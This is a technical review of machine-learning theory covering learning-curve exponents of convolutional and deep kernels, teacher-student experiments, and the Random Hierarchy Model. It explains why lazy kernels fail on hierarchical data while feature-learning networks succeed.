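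A network with one convolutional layer and a linear readout has only the first sector. Its kernel is a sum of separate patch terms, so its predictions are always sums of functions of single patches. Suppose the label is the product of two independent signs, one determined by one patch and the other by a distant patch, and each sign is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Given only one patch, the label is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, so it is uncorrelated with every function of a single patch. The best sum of such functions is therefore zero everywhere, and more examples cannot reduce the error below that of predicting zero.

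The one-layer kernel does well on targets that it can represent, because its β does not depend on the input dimension. For ridgeless regression on targets made of random functions of t adjacent inputs, Favero and colleagues found that β = α/s when the kernel's filter size s is at least t. Here α measures the smoothness of the target and is 1 for a function as rough as those that a Laplace kernel generates. A filter larger than t therefore needs more data to reach the same error. If s is smaller than t, the error levels off above zero. Weight sharing leaves β unchanged and only divides the number of examples needed by the number of patches.

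### Learning local and global targets

A deep convolutional kernel can represent global functions and still learn local ones quickly. Suppose that the target depends on one meta-patch of layer l and that its smoothness is τ, meaning roughly that its derivatives up to order τ have finite mean square. The last hidden layer, L, covers the whole input. The exponent then follows in three steps from the rule that the kernel learns the top P components:

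1. Most eigenfunctions belong to the last sector. About k^(d_eff(L)) of them have a frequency below k, so the P-th largest eigenvalue is of order P^(−(2ν+d_eff(L))/d_eff(L)).
2. The target's own components lie in sectors 1 to l. In sector l, the eigenvalue k^(−2ν−d_eff(l)) exceeds the P-th eigenvalue up to a cutoff frequency k* = P^((2ν+d_eff(L)) / (d_eff(L)·(2ν+d_eff(l)))).
3. The part of the target above the cutoff remains unlearned. For a target of smoothness τ, its mean square is of order k*^(−2τ).

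The result is

β = [2τ/(2ν + d_eff(l))] · [(2ν + d_eff(L))/d_eff(L)].

Take τ = 3/2, ν = 1/2 and a full effective dimension of 32. With a thousand examples, the cutoff frequency is about 11 for a target on a two-dimensional meta-patch and about 1.2 for a global target. The exponents for targets of different sizes are:

| Effective dimension of the target | β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
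|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 1.03 | 2 times |
| 4 | 0.62 | 3 times |
| 8 | 0.34 | 7.5 times |
| 16 | 0.18 | 45 times |
| 32 (global) | 3/32 ≈ 0.09 | about 1,600 times |

By the same reasoning, a fully connected kernel has β = 3/32 for every row of the table. Cagnetta and colleagues call the deep kernel adaptive to the spatial structure of the target, because nobody has to specify which scale matters. A sum of local functions at different positions has the same exponent as one of them.

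Part of this advantage is proved. With noisy labels and the best ridge penalty, the source and capacity bound guarantees the convolutional kernel a β of at least 0.51 for the target on a two-dimensional meta-patch, so about four times the data is enough to halve the error. For a fully connected kernel, the bound guarantees only 3/35, or about 0.09. As the number of patches grows, the convolutional kernel's guaranteed β tends to 2τ/(2τ + 2ν + d_eff(l)), which is 0.5 here, while the fully connected kernel's falls to zero.

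The exponents describe behaviour for large P. The eigenvalue formula holds for high frequencies, and a global cutoff of 1.2 is not a high frequency. The table is therefore more reliable for comparing targets of different sizes than for predicting the error with a few thousand examples.

### Teacher-student experiments

Both groups tested their exponents in teacher-student experiments. The labels come from a random function whose covariance is the teacher kernel, and a second kernel, the student, learns from P labelled examples. The teacher's filter sizes and depth control the size of the meta-patches on which the target function depends.

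Cagnetta and colleagues ran experiments with 128 to 8,192 training examples, 8,192 test points and 16 random repetitions. A student with three hidden layers learned targets from teachers with one, two and three hidden layers. When the teacher had one or two hidden layers, the target was a sum of local functions, and the learning-curve exponent stayed well away from zero. The three-hidden-layer teacher produced a global target, and the student was subject to the curse of dimensionality. Students with two hidden layers also learned global targets more slowly as the number of input variables grew. The measured slopes agreed closely with the ridgeless formula.

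The deep student's flexibility can lower its β. For a one-layer teacher with the roughness of an NTK and patches of three numbers, a matching one-layer student reaches β = 1/2, while the formula for the deep student tends to 1/3 as the number of patches grows. But the one-layer student can learn only this kind of target.

The theory assumes normalised, non-overlapping patches, but the experiments gave the same slopes for inputs drawn from a cube or a Gaussian distribution, and for overlapping patches. With label noise of standard deviation 0.1 and the best penalty for each P, the error fell at the rate predicted by the source and capacity bound. Favero and colleagues ran similar tests for one-layer kernels with up to 128 repetitions. The predicted slope was already visible with a few hundred to a thousand examples, and the curse of dimensionality returned when the filter covered the whole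 input.

In these experiments, the teacher is always a random function of the type the theory describes. The evidence from real images is more limited. Cagnetta and colleagues trained kernels to distinguish pairs of CIFAR10 classes, such as planes and cars. Deep convolutional kernels had the lowest error on every pair they tried, and shallow kernels, convolutional or not, had the highest. To check that their simplified architecture was not too far from normal practice, they also removed pooling and the overlap between patches from LeNet, a small convolutional network. Its accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 62% to 53%, so these elements matter somewhat.

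### What convolution and pooling each save

Misiakiewicz and Mei (2021), in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, rigorously measured the gains from convolution and pooling separately. Their inputs have d variables, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and their kernel has one convolutional layer with overlapping patches of q adjacent variables. The eigenfunctions are products of variables, such as x₁x₂x₃. Without pooling, the kernel gives a nonzero eigenvalue only to products whose variables all lie in one patch, so with q = 3 it can represent x₁x₂x₃ + x₄x₆ + x₅ but not x₁x₄.

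This restriction removes most functions. For d = 30 and q = 10, the space of all functions has 2^30 dimensions, or about a billion, while the space of sums of patch functions has 15,361. To learn a polynomial of degree 3, a kernel has to learn every product of three variables whose eigenvalue falls in the same range. There are 4,060 such products, but only 1,080 of them have all three variables within ten adjacent positions.

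Pooling then favours functions that change little when the input shifts. Averaging over ω neighbouring positions multiplies the eigenvalues of shift-invariant functions by ω and shrinks those of functions that vary quickly with position. Global pooling sets the eigenvalues of all functions that are not shift-invariant to zero. For a shift-invariant target of degree ℓ built from patches of size q, the required number of examples grows as follows:

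| Kernel | Examples needed, up to constants | d = 30, q = 10, ω = 5, ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | d^ℓ | 27,000 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | d · q^(ℓ−1) | 3,000 |
| Patches covering the whole input, global pooling | d^(ℓ−1) | 900 |
| Convolutional, pooling over ω positions | d · q^(ℓ−1)/ω | 600 |
| Convolutional, global pooling | q^(ℓ−1) | 100 |

Convolution saves a factor of (d/q)^(ℓ−1), which grows with the degree of the target, while pooling saves at most a factor of d at any degree.

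Misiakiewicz and Mei proved that these growth rates hold for large d and q, with no need to tune the ridge penalty. For pooling over part of the input, they proved the rate for a simplified kernel with non-overlapping pooling regions. They also simulated the case in the last column with the target x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄ + …, summed over all positions. The five kernels reached a small error in the predicted order and at close to the predicted numbers of examples.

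A second target had the same terms with alternating signs, so shifting the input by one position flipped the sign of the output. The kernels without pooling learned this target exactly as fast as the first. Pooling over five positions slowed learning, and the kernels with global pooling never did better than predicting zero.

### Inputs with more and more variables

The exponents of Cagnetta and colleagues apply when the input size is fixed and the number of examples grows. In *Eigenspace Restructuring*, Xiao (2022) let both grow, with P = d^γ examples for inputs of d variables, where γ is fixed and d goes to infinity. The eigenfunctions are again products of functions of single patches. Xiao assigned each one a learning index r and proved that its eigenvalue is of order d^(−r). With d^γ examples, the kernel learns every eigenfunction with r below γ and none with r above γ.

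The index is the sum of two costs:

- The frequency index measures the degree. If each patch contains d^α variables, every degree costs α.
- The spatial index measures how far apart the patches are in the network's tree. Every connection on the shortest tree that joins the patches to the output has a cost, which is α for a node with d^α inputs.

For example, take an input of 256 variables, split into 16 patches of 16, and a target that is a polynomial of degree 4 involving two neighbouring patches. For a fully connected kernel, the patch is the whole input and only the frequency counts. Each degree adds 1, so the index is 4. With one convolutional layer followed by fully connected ones, each degree adds 1/2 and the connection from each of the two patches to the output adds another 1/2, so the index is 3. In a deep network that combines four patches at a time, each degree still adds 1/2, but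 each connection adds 1/4. The two patches share a parent, so the tree has three connections and the index is 2.75. Ignoring constants, the three networks need about 4.3 billion, 17 million and 4.2 million examples.

If the two patches are far apart, the deep network needs four connections instead of three, and its index rises to 3. For a product of only two variables in distant patches, the deep network's index is 2, the same as for the fully connected kernel. The deep kernel therefore learns simple long-range interactions as quickly as a fully connected one, and complicated short-range interactions much faster. Smaller patches and more layers widen the range of interactions it can learn. With d^2.8 examples and patches and filters of size d^0.1, it can learn interactions of degree up to 17 between neighbouring patches. A fully connected kernel with the same number of examples can learn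 only up to degree 2.

Xiao tested these predictions on inputs of 256 variables, using kernel regression and finite-width networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, and found good agreement. The theorems assume patches drawn uniformly and independently from spheres, which Xiao calls a strong assumption.

Xiao concludes that infinitely wide deep convolutional networks can overcome the curse of dimensionality, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues found that they suffer from it on global targets. The two results concern different targets and different limits. Xiao's theorem covers polynomials whose degree stays bounded as d grows. Each has a fixed index, so the number of examples needed is a fixed power of d, even if the polynomial connects distant patches. Cagnetta and colleagues studied how fast the error goes to zero on targets with a limited number of derivatives, which have components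 at every frequency and on every combination of patches. Bringing the error to zero requires learning components of ever higher degree, so the number of examples needed exceeds any fixed power of d.

If 256 variables are split into 64 patches of four, the products of one variable from each patch lie outside Xiao's class. There are 4^64 of these products, or about 3 × 10^38. A kernel that depends only on the dot products of the patches gives them all the same eigenvalue, so it cannot learn any one of them until it has enough examples to learn them all.

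### Targets produced by random deep networks

A global target with no structure except smoothness is hard for any method to learn. Cagnetta and colleagues studied whether a target with the same hierarchy as the network is easier, using the output of a deep convolutional network with random weights and infinite width. They concluded that no method can learn such targets with an error that falls faster than P^(−3/d_eff(L)). At that rate, with an effective dimension of 32, halving the error takes about 1,600 times as much data.

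At infinite width, the output of a random network is a Gaussian random function whose covariance is the kernel for training only the readout. When this covariance is known, Bayesian inference gives the prediction with the smallest possible average squared error. For noiseless data, this prediction equals that of ridgeless kernel regression with the covariance as its kernel. Kernel regression is therefore optimal here, and its exponent follows from the earlier formula with τ = ν = 3/2 and a global target. In this matched case, the sum of the components beyond the first P is a proven lower bound on the error, so the conclusion does not depend on the replica method.

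The reason is that the target's coefficients are independent random numbers. Learning some of them gives no information about the others, and P examples provide only P numbers. The hierarchy determines only how large the coefficients typically are.

These targets can still be partly learned from a number of examples polynomial in d. In Xiao's setting, about d^g eigenfunctions have index g, each with an eigenvalue of order d^(−g), so together they account for a share of the random function's variance that does not vanish as d grows. Learning each further part of the function requires a number of examples that grows as a higher power of d.

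No method can beat kernel regression on these targets, so the result does not show a gap between kernels and networks that learn features. It does show that a hierarchy of connections between small and large patches is not enough to explain why images are learnable, since functions with exactly this hierarchy can be as hard to learn as global functions without it.

Cagnetta and colleagues suggest a much smaller family of targets, compositionally sparse functions such as g(h₁(x₁), h₂(x₂)), in which h₁ and h₂ each reduce one half of the input to a single number. A random network of infinite width instead passes on infinitely many numbers from each half. Earlier work on information limits had shown that a small number of examples is enough to determine functions in the smaller family, but not that gradient descent finds them. In preliminary experiments with random g, h₁ and h₂, Cagnetta and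 colleagues found signs that deep convolutional networks in the lazy regime cannot learn these functions efficiently either. They left open whether networks that learn features can.

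## How can hierarchical data be defined so that the needed examples can be counted?

The Random Hierarchy Model (RHM) is a family of synthetic classification tasks in which small groups of symbols combine into larger groups over several levels. A single symbol represents each group at the next level, so the tasks are compositionally sparse. Cagnetta and colleagues designed the tasks so that simple formulas give the number of possible inputs and the number of examples at which the hierarchy becomes detectable in the training data.

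### The rules of the model

Every example starts as a class label. A rule replaces the label with a string of s symbols, further rules replace each of these with s symbols from the level below, and after L levels the result is an input of d = s^L symbols. In detail:

- There are n_c classes, and each level below them has its own vocabulary of v symbols.
- Every class and every hidden symbol has m rules. Each rule replaces it with a particular string of s symbols.
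- Two different symbols never have a string in common, so there is no ambiguity.
- A random draw fixes all the rules before any data exist. Every example of the task then follows the same rules, and they apply at every position of a level.
- Each time a symbol expands, its m rules are equally likely, and the choice does not depend on the other choices.

The m strings of one symbol are synonyms, since replacing one with another never changes the label. Each string of s symbols has only one possible parent, so the input determines the label. The v symbols of a level therefore need mv different strings, but only v^s exist, so m can be at most v^(s−1).

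The tree above the input contains 1 + s + … + s^(L−1) = (d − 1)/(s − 1) symbols, counting the label, and each of them can expand in m ways. The number of distinct inputs is therefore

P_max = n_c · m^((d−1)/(s−1)).

If m = v^(s−1) and n_c = v, this equals v^d, so every possible string of d symbols is a valid input.

### A grammar with 81 inputs

Take L = 2 and s = 2, with three classes, three input letters a, b and c, and three hidden symbols d, e and f in between. (In formulas, d still means the input length, which is 4 here.) With m = 3, the rules could be:

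| Class or symbol | Its three strings |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | dd, ee, df |
| Class 2 | de, ed, ff |
| Class 3 | ef, fd, fe |
| d | ab, ac, ca |
| e | aa, bb, cc |
| f | ba, bc, cb |

To generate an input of class 2, we pick one of its strings, such as ed, then replace e with one of its pairs, such as cc, and d with one of its pairs, such as ab, which gives ccab. Each class has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 inputs, and together the classes contain all 81 four-letter strings.

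### Why only the hierarchy can help

Smoothness does not help with this task, because inputs that differ in one letter usually have different labels. For example, abab stands for dd and belongs to class 1, while abaa stands for de and belongs to class 2. Of the 648 ways to change one letter of an input, 516 (about 80%) change the class. For v = m = n_c = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, an average of 70% of one-letter changes change the class over random rules, because the changed pair gets a new parent with probability 8/9 at each level, and (8/9)³ ≈ 0.70.

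The data are not low-dimensional either, since all 81 strings are equally likely and the four letters are independent. With fewer synonyms, only some strings are valid. For v = n_c = 8, m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3, 131,072 of the 16.8 million possible strings are valid. The same hierarchy of rules determines which strings are valid, so this restriction is part of the hierarchical structure.

The label also depends on all four letters, so a few directions in the input are not enough to predict it. It is not a sum of separate patch terms either, because changing the second hidden symbol from d to e turns class 1 into class 2 if the first symbol is d, but class 2 into class 1 if the first is e.

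Each step is simple. Two tables of nine entries, one for pairs of letters and one for pairs of hidden symbols, are enough to label all 81 inputs. With v = m = n_c = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, three tables of 64 entries are enough to label 16.8 million inputs. A learner given the hidden symbols could fill in these tables quickly, but the training data contain only inputs and labels.

### Earlier tree models

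In *Why and When Can Deep*, Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016) studied how well networks can represent compositional functions, not how many examples they need to learn them. They attributed the advantage of deep networks over shallow ones to locality at each level, not to weight sharing. The rule that labels an RHM input is a discrete compositional function.

Mossel (2016), in *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models*, took a model from evolutionary biology, in which the tree connects whole objects instead of the parts of one object. Each leaf is a species with a string of DNA, and a label such as "dog" covers all leaves below some node. From parent to child, each letter survives with probability λ and otherwise changes to a random letter. Mossel compared two ways of labelling the leaves when only some labels are available:

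- A shallow algorithm uses only summary counts from the labelled examples, such as how often each letter occurs at each position under each label. If every node has b children and bλ² < 1, it does hardly better than guessing in a deep tree.
- A deep algorithm uses correlations between letters across all the data. It can reconstruct the tree and recover every well-represented label if bλ exceeds 1 by some margin, the alphabet is large enough and the strings are long enough.

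With b = 2 and λ = 0.6, bλ is 1.2 and bλ² is 0.72, so only the deep algorithm can work. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws* (2026) cites later results by Mossel and others showing that low-degree methods also fail when bλ² < 1. These results do not concern gradient descent, and Ren and colleagues note that Mossel left the connection to training deep networks unresolved.

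The closest predecessor of the RHM is the model in *A Provably Correct Algorithm for Deep Learning that Actually Works* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2018). It generates an image level by level, starting from the label. A coarse image of semantic classes, such as sky and grass, expands into a finer image of edges and textures, and finally into pixels. Each semantic class has its own set of patches, all sets have the same size, and the patches in a set are equally likely, as in the RHM. A simple version for images of digits, given as an illustration, could generate about 10^55 different images.

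Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also had to assume that the semantic classes are related to the label in sufficiently different ways. Their 2019 paper, *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, shows why such a condition matters. They trained a network with one hidden layer to compute the parity of 5 unknown bits among 128, where each bit is +1 or −1 and the parity is the product of the five. Training failed completely when both values were equally likely, but the network learned the task perfectly when each bit was +1 with probability 0.6. In the balanced case no single bit is correlated with the parity, while in the other case each relevant bit has a small correlation with it, about 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. They also proved that, without such correlations, no gradient-based algorithm can efficiently learn the tree-structured functions they studied. In *The Implications of Local Correlation on Learning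 Some Deep Functions*, they observed that small patches of natural images are correlated with the label.

The RHM draws its rules at random instead of assuming correlations. Random rules almost always produce some correlation between a patch and the label, and its typical size can be calculated. The correlations disappear only if the rules are chosen to balance exactly. Cagnetta and colleagues built such a version of the RHM, whose smallest case, v = m = n_c = 2, is the parity problem. Deep networks need a number of examples exponential in the input length to learn this version.

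### Where the correlations come from

In the small grammar, the strings of class 1 begin with d twice, with e once and never with f. Counting the first symbols of all nine strings gives the probability of each class:

| First hidden symbol | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| e | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| f | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

An input that begins with ab, ac or ca has the probabilities in the first row. Synonyms have exactly the same probabilities because, given a symbol, the choice of string doesn't depend on the class. Pairs with different parents usually have different probabilities. A learner can therefore group the pairs into synonyms by counting, without seeing the symbols d, e and f.

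The second half of the input gives no such information, because each of d, e and f appears there exactly once per class. But the same rules apply at both positions, so the groups found from the first pair also hold for the second.

A single letter carries a weaker signal. If the input begins with a, the first hidden symbol is d with probability 2/3 and e with probability 1/3. Averaging the corresponding rows with these weights gives class probabilities of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9.

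### How many examples reveal them

For large m and n_c, the size of this signal and the number of examples needed to detect it follow from a short calculation:

1. Fix a class and one input position. L successive rules lead from the label to that position, so there are m^L equally likely sequences of rules. On average, m^L/v of them produce a given letter.
2. The actual number depends on the random rules. If the sequences were independent, it would vary by about √(m^L/v) from class to class, or √(v/m^L) relative to the average. This is the signal.
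3. Among P training examples, about P/(v·n_c) belong to the class and have the letter at that position. Such a count varies by about its square root from one training set to another, so the relative sampling noise is √(v·n_c/P).
4. The signal and the noise are equal when v/m^L = v·n_c/P, which gives

P_c = n_c · m^L.

The vocabulary size cancels out because each letter is rarer in a larger vocabulary, which increases the relative signal and the relative noise by the same factor. For whole patches, both increase by a factor of √m.

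The independence assumed in step 2 is a simplification, because different sequences share rules. Cagnetta and colleagues also did the full calculation, subtracting the variation common to all classes because a letter that is frequent in every class gives no information about the label. The variance of what remains grows by a factor of about m per level, which gives the same signal for large vocabularies. The formula is rough for small vocabularies. For the grammar above, it predicts a relative signal of 0.58 for a single letter, but the actual value is 0.44 at the first position and zero at the other three.

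For v = m = n_c = 8 and s = 2, the numbers are:

| Levels L | Input length | P_max | Relative signal of one letter | P_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 0.35 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.7 × 10^7 | 0.125 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 0.044 | 32,768 |

With three levels, a letter typically moves the probability of a class about 1.6 percentage points away from 12.5%. The noise is twice as large as this signal with 1,024 examples and half as large with 16,384.

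Each additional level squares P_max but multiplies P_c by only 8. In terms of the input length d, P_c = n_c · d^(ln m/ln s), which is 8d³ here, so P_c grows as a power of d while P_max grows exponentially. With four levels, P_c is about one 8.6-billionth of the possible inputs. The small grammar can illustrate the mechanism but not the size of this gap, because its P_c of 27 is a third of its inputs.

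P_c is a property of the data, so having P_c examples does not guarantee that a given method learns the task. A deep network that learns features can use the correlations to group synonyms, while a fixed kernel can use them but does not build further levels on them. P_c is also not a strict minimum, because a clustering method that compares all n_c class probabilities together can identify synonyms with about √n_c · m^L examples.

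### What the model leaves out

The RHM is a special case of a context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules that linguists use to describe sentence structure. It simplifies real data by giving every input a tree of the same shape, making all the rules of a symbol equally likely, and allowing no string to have two readings. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, point out that natural language satisfies neither of the last two conditions. Researchers have since relaxed each of these simplifications.

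**Unequal frequencies.** Word frequencies roughly follow a power law. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, gave the k-th most common rule of each symbol a probability f_k proportional to k^(−(1+a)) at one level and kept the other levels uniform. Learning each rule then takes n_c·m^(L−1)/f_k examples, with n_c = v. For v = m = 8, L = 3 and a = 1, the most common rule needs about 780 examples and the rarest about 50,000, compared with 4,096 when all are equally likely. The error therefore falls gradually, as P^(−a/(1+a)) once P is well above n_c·m^(L−1). The exponent depends on the rule frequencies, while the hierarchy sets how many examples are needed to reach this stage. Learning curves of deep convolutional networks agreed with this prediction.

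A drawing of a dog still shows a dog if its lines shift slightly. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) adds this property to hierarchical data by inserting uninformative blank symbols. Each informative symbol sits at a random place among s₀ blanks, and each blank expands into more blanks, so small shifts of the informative symbols leave the label unchanged. In experiments, convolutional networks needed about (s₀ + 1)²·n_c·m^L examples, up to a constant. Similar networks without weight sharing needed about (s₀ + 1)^L·n_c·m^L, up to a factor that depends on s and L. With s = 2, s₀ = 2 and L = 3, blanks lengthen the input from 8 to 216 symbols but multiply the number of examples needed by only 9 with weight sharing and 27 without it. Weight sharing therefore matters more when the positions of the parts vary.

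Cagnetta and Wyart removed the class label and had the model predict the last symbol of a string from the others, as language models do. The relevant correlations are then between the last symbol and the earlier ones, and they weaken with distance on the tree. If the lowest common ancestor is ℓ levels up, the number of examples needed to detect the correlation is proportional to v·m^(2ℓ−1). For v = 32 and m = 8, this expression equals 256 for neighbours in the same pair, 16,384 one level higher and about a million at the third level. If m = v^(s−1), all strings are equally likely, so the earlier symbols give no information about the last one.

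**Variable trees.** In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026), a symbol can expand into either two or three symbols. With L levels, sentences contain between 2^L and 3^L symbols, and a learner has to work out which neighbouring symbols belong together. The grouping can be ambiguous even though no two symbols expand into the same string. For example, abc may come from one symbol, or ab may come from one symbol while c begins the next group. Similarly, in the English phrase "the complex houses", "houses" may be a noun or a verb.

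More context often resolves such local ambiguity. But if a symbol has too many rules, whole sentences become compatible with several labels, and no method can classify them reliably. Parley and colleagues predicted that the number of examples needed still grows only as a power of the number of rules and the vocabulary size, and experiments with convolutional networks and transformers confirmed this. The grammars they studied place every input symbol at the same depth, whereas words in a natural-language sentence can be at different depths.

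## What happens when a kernel is trained on hierarchical data?

On the Random Hierarchy Model, the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network learns some of the link between patches and label but does not solve the task. This holds even when the network's layers match the hierarchy exactly and the training set contains almost every possible input. The same architecture reaches a low error with far fewer training inputs when it learns features. The direct evidence is one experiment on inputs of four symbols, in an appendix to Cagnetta and colleagues' paper on the model.

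### The lazy experiment

The experiment covers several vocabulary sizes v, on a task with two levels (L = 2) and patches of two symbols (s = 2). The number of classes and the number of rules per symbol both equal the vocabulary size (n_c = m = v). Every string of four symbols is then a valid input, so P_max = v⁴, which is 4,096 for v = 8. A deep network that learns features needs about n_c·m^L = v³ examples, or 512 for v = 8.

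The architecture has two hidden convolutional layers with filters of size two, followed by a linear readout. The receptive field of a first-layer neuron covers one pair of symbols, and that of a second-layer neuron covers both pairs. Cagnetta and colleagues used the exact formula for this network's neural tangent kernel, so the lazy result does not depend on a particular finite width.

They trained the kernel by logistic regression until convergence. This method computes a weighted sum of similarities, f_c, for each class c, and gives class c the probability e^(f_c) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels of the training examples as probable as possible.

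For comparison, they trained finite networks of the same architecture under the maximal update parametrisation, with between 4v² and 8v² channels per layer (256 to 512 for v = 8). In both cases, they sampled the training inputs without replacement and drew the test inputs from the remaining ones.

The networks that learned features reached a low test error once P exceeded roughly v³. The kernel's test error stayed well above zero even when P was close to P_max.

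The appendix describes the rules as the maximal case m = v^s, but this is a misprint because m can be at most v^(s−1). The main text has m = v^(s−1), which equals v for s = 2 and agrees with the figure's caption and its value of P_max. Wyart's slides, *On the learnability of hierarchical data*, also give m = v^(s−1) for the same result.

### What the kernel learns from single patches

For P well below P*, the learning curves of the kernel and the feature-learning network coincide. Cagnetta and colleagues attribute this to local correlations between patches and the label, which both a convolutional kernel and a trained network can use.

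The coincidence only weakly supports this explanation, because the feature-learning network has not learned the task at that stage either. Training the kernel on the version of the model without local correlations would be a stronger test. The paper reports results on that version only for feature-learning networks, and for v > 2 their error stays close to random guessing even when they are trained on more than 90% of all inputs.

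In the small grammar with 81 inputs, only the first pair is informative on its own. The most frequent class for that pair is correct with probability 2/3 if the pair stands for d or f, and 1/3 if it stands for e. Predicting the class from single patches is therefore right in 5/9 of cases, compared with 1/3 for guessing.

A more general method gives each pair a score for every class, adds the scores of the two pairs and chooses the class with the highest total. No such scores can classify every input correctly, because dd and ee belong to class 1 while de and ed belong to class 2. Class 1's total lead over class 2 would have to be positive across dd and ee and negative across de and ed, but the two totals are equal because they add up the same scores. This is the exclusive-or problem, in which the answer depends on whether two things match.

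Because of similar contradictions elsewhere in the grammar, no sum of scores can classify more than 63 of the 81 inputs (7/9) correctly. A sum of scores fitted to all 81 inputs by logistic regression reproduces the class frequencies of the first pair and has an accuracy of only 5/9.

### Where the help from single patches ends

A kernel with one convolutional layer can represent only such sums. The deep kernel can represent any labelling of the 81 inputs, but it learns functions of a single patch much more easily than functions of both. We can calculate this exactly from the recursion for the convolutional NTK, with each letter encoded as three numbers, one of them 1 and the others 0. Apart from the constant function, the kernel has 80 components, in five groups:

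| Letters on which the component depends | Number of components | Eigenvalue of each | Share of the labels' variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter | 8 | 0.149 | 10% |
| Both letters of one pair | 8 | 0.034 | 12% |
| One letter from each pair | 16 | 0.011 | 2% |
| Three letters | 32 | 0.0042 | 24% |
| All four letters | 16 | 0.0027 | 52% |

The first two rows contain the local correlations, which account for 22% of the label variance. More than half of the variance lies in the components with the smallest eigenvalue, which the kernel learns last.

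The local share shrinks as the vocabulary or the number of levels grows. With two levels, s = 2 and n_c = m = v, single pairs account for a share of 2/(v + 1) on average over random rules, which is 22% for v = 8 and 6% for v = 32. Each additional level multiplies the share by 2/(v + 1), so for v = 8 and three levels it is about 5%.

The number of global components, which depend on all four symbols, grows almost as fast as the number of inputs. For v = 8, they make up 7⁴ = 2,401 of the 4,096 components and account for 47% of the label variance on average. The kernel depends only on how many symbols match in each pair, so it gives all 2,401 the same eigenvalue and cannot learn some before others. It therefore needs thousands of examples to learn this part of the labels, while a feature-learning network needs about 512 for the whole task.

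The deep kernel fails even when it is trained on almost all the inputs. Suppose we train it on 80 of the 81 inputs by ridgeless regression, which fits every training label exactly, and then predict the class of the remaining one. If we do this for each input in turn, the kernel is right 9 times out of 81, whereas guessing would be right about 27 times.

For example, the left-out input abab stands for dd and belongs to class 1, but the kernel predicts class 2. Under the kernel, the inputs most similar to abab are the eight that differ from it in a single letter. Four of these belong to class 2, three to class 1 and one to class 3. A learner that knew the hidden symbols could instead use the eight other inputs that stand for dd, all of which are in the training set.

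This grammar is harder for a kernel than most because changing one letter changes the class in about 80% of cases, compared with 56% on average for random rules with v = 3. With random rules, a kernel would still have to infer the last label from inputs that merely look similar.

### Detecting synonyms without replacing them

The similarity the kernel assigns to two pairs doesn't depend on whether they are synonyms. Four pairs share one letter with ab in the same position (aa, ac, bb and cb), and one of these, ac, is a synonym of ab. The other four (ba, bc, ca and cc) share no letter with ab in the same position, and one of these, ca, is also a synonym. A pair's similarity to ab therefore doesn't help to decide whether it is a synonym, and training in the lazy regime cannot change the similarities.

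After enough examples, the trained kernel can still give the synonyms ab, ac and ca the same votes, because inputs beginning with any of them are often in class 1. But it cannot replace the three pairs with one symbol and treat the shorter string as a new, easier problem. It therefore has to learn about combinations of two pairs separately for ab, ac and ca.

Ren and colleagues prove that a deep network can learn these tasks even though each of its layers is close to a kernel method, which shows how much this step matters. Each layer computes fixed random features of a patch, which approximate a Gaussian kernel, and fits a readout by ridge regression to predict the label from the first patch alone. The readout's outputs approximate the class probabilities for that patch, so synonyms get nearly the same output. The next layer takes these outputs as its inputs.

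In the small grammar, the first layer would turn the nine pairs of letters into three clearly different outputs, one for each hidden symbol. The second layer would then have to distinguish only 9 combinations instead of 81. For v = 8 and two levels, the number falls from 4,096 to 64. A single kernel applied to the whole input has no such intermediate stage, even if its formula has as many layers as the hierarchy has levels.

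### How far one experiment goes

The lazy experiment shows that a matching architecture is not enough, at least for this task and this training method. It gives much less evidence about how the number of examples needed grows with input length.

All inputs in the experiment have four symbols. At that length, P_max is only v times larger than the number of examples a feature-learning network needs, so the experiment cannot distinguish exponential growth in d from growth as a high power of d. The conclusion that growth is exponential depends on the argument about global components and on P_max growing exponentially with d. Longer inputs can be tested if the vocabulary is small. With three levels and v = 3 there are 6,561 possible inputs, few enough for an exact kernel computation, and with v = 4 there are 65,536.

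Since the test inputs never appear in the training set, memorising the training inputs cannot lower the error. If the test inputs came from the whole set, a method that had memorised 90% of all inputs would be wrong on at most 10% of them. The result therefore means that the kernel generalises poorly to unseen inputs, however few remain.

Cagnetta and colleagues used one loss function and trained to convergence, but a penalty or early stopping might lower the error somewhat. The theory of kernel learning curves mostly concerns squared error, so it does not directly predict the curves of logistic regression. The experiment also covered only the maximal case, in which every string is a valid input. Fewer synonyms would make the set of valid inputs much smaller, and Cagnetta and colleagues did not test how a kernel would do in that case.

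Later papers describe the evidence differently. Parley and colleagues write that methods that do not rebuild the hidden tree cannot learn such tasks from a polynomial number of examples, and cite the original RHM paper as showing this in detail. Ren and colleagues call the gap between deep and shallow models a conjecture based on numerical results and heuristic arguments, and prove only that deep networks succeed. Their more cautious description fits the lazy experiment better.

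### Tests on other hierarchical data

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the lazy experiment with longer inputs or other rules. Wyart concludes in his slides that lazy convolutional networks escape the curse of dimensionality for local functions but not for hierarchical ones. However, the slides draw on the same group's work.

Most later studies of the RHM train networks but not kernels. Cagnetta and colleagues studied rules with power-law frequencies by training convolutional networks to predict the class and transformers to predict the last symbol. They argue that kernel-based theories of learning curves cannot explain modern language and vision models, but their main experiments do not include a kernel. Unequal frequencies might make the task easier for a kernel, since it could do well on common patches before the training data included the rare ones, but this is untested.

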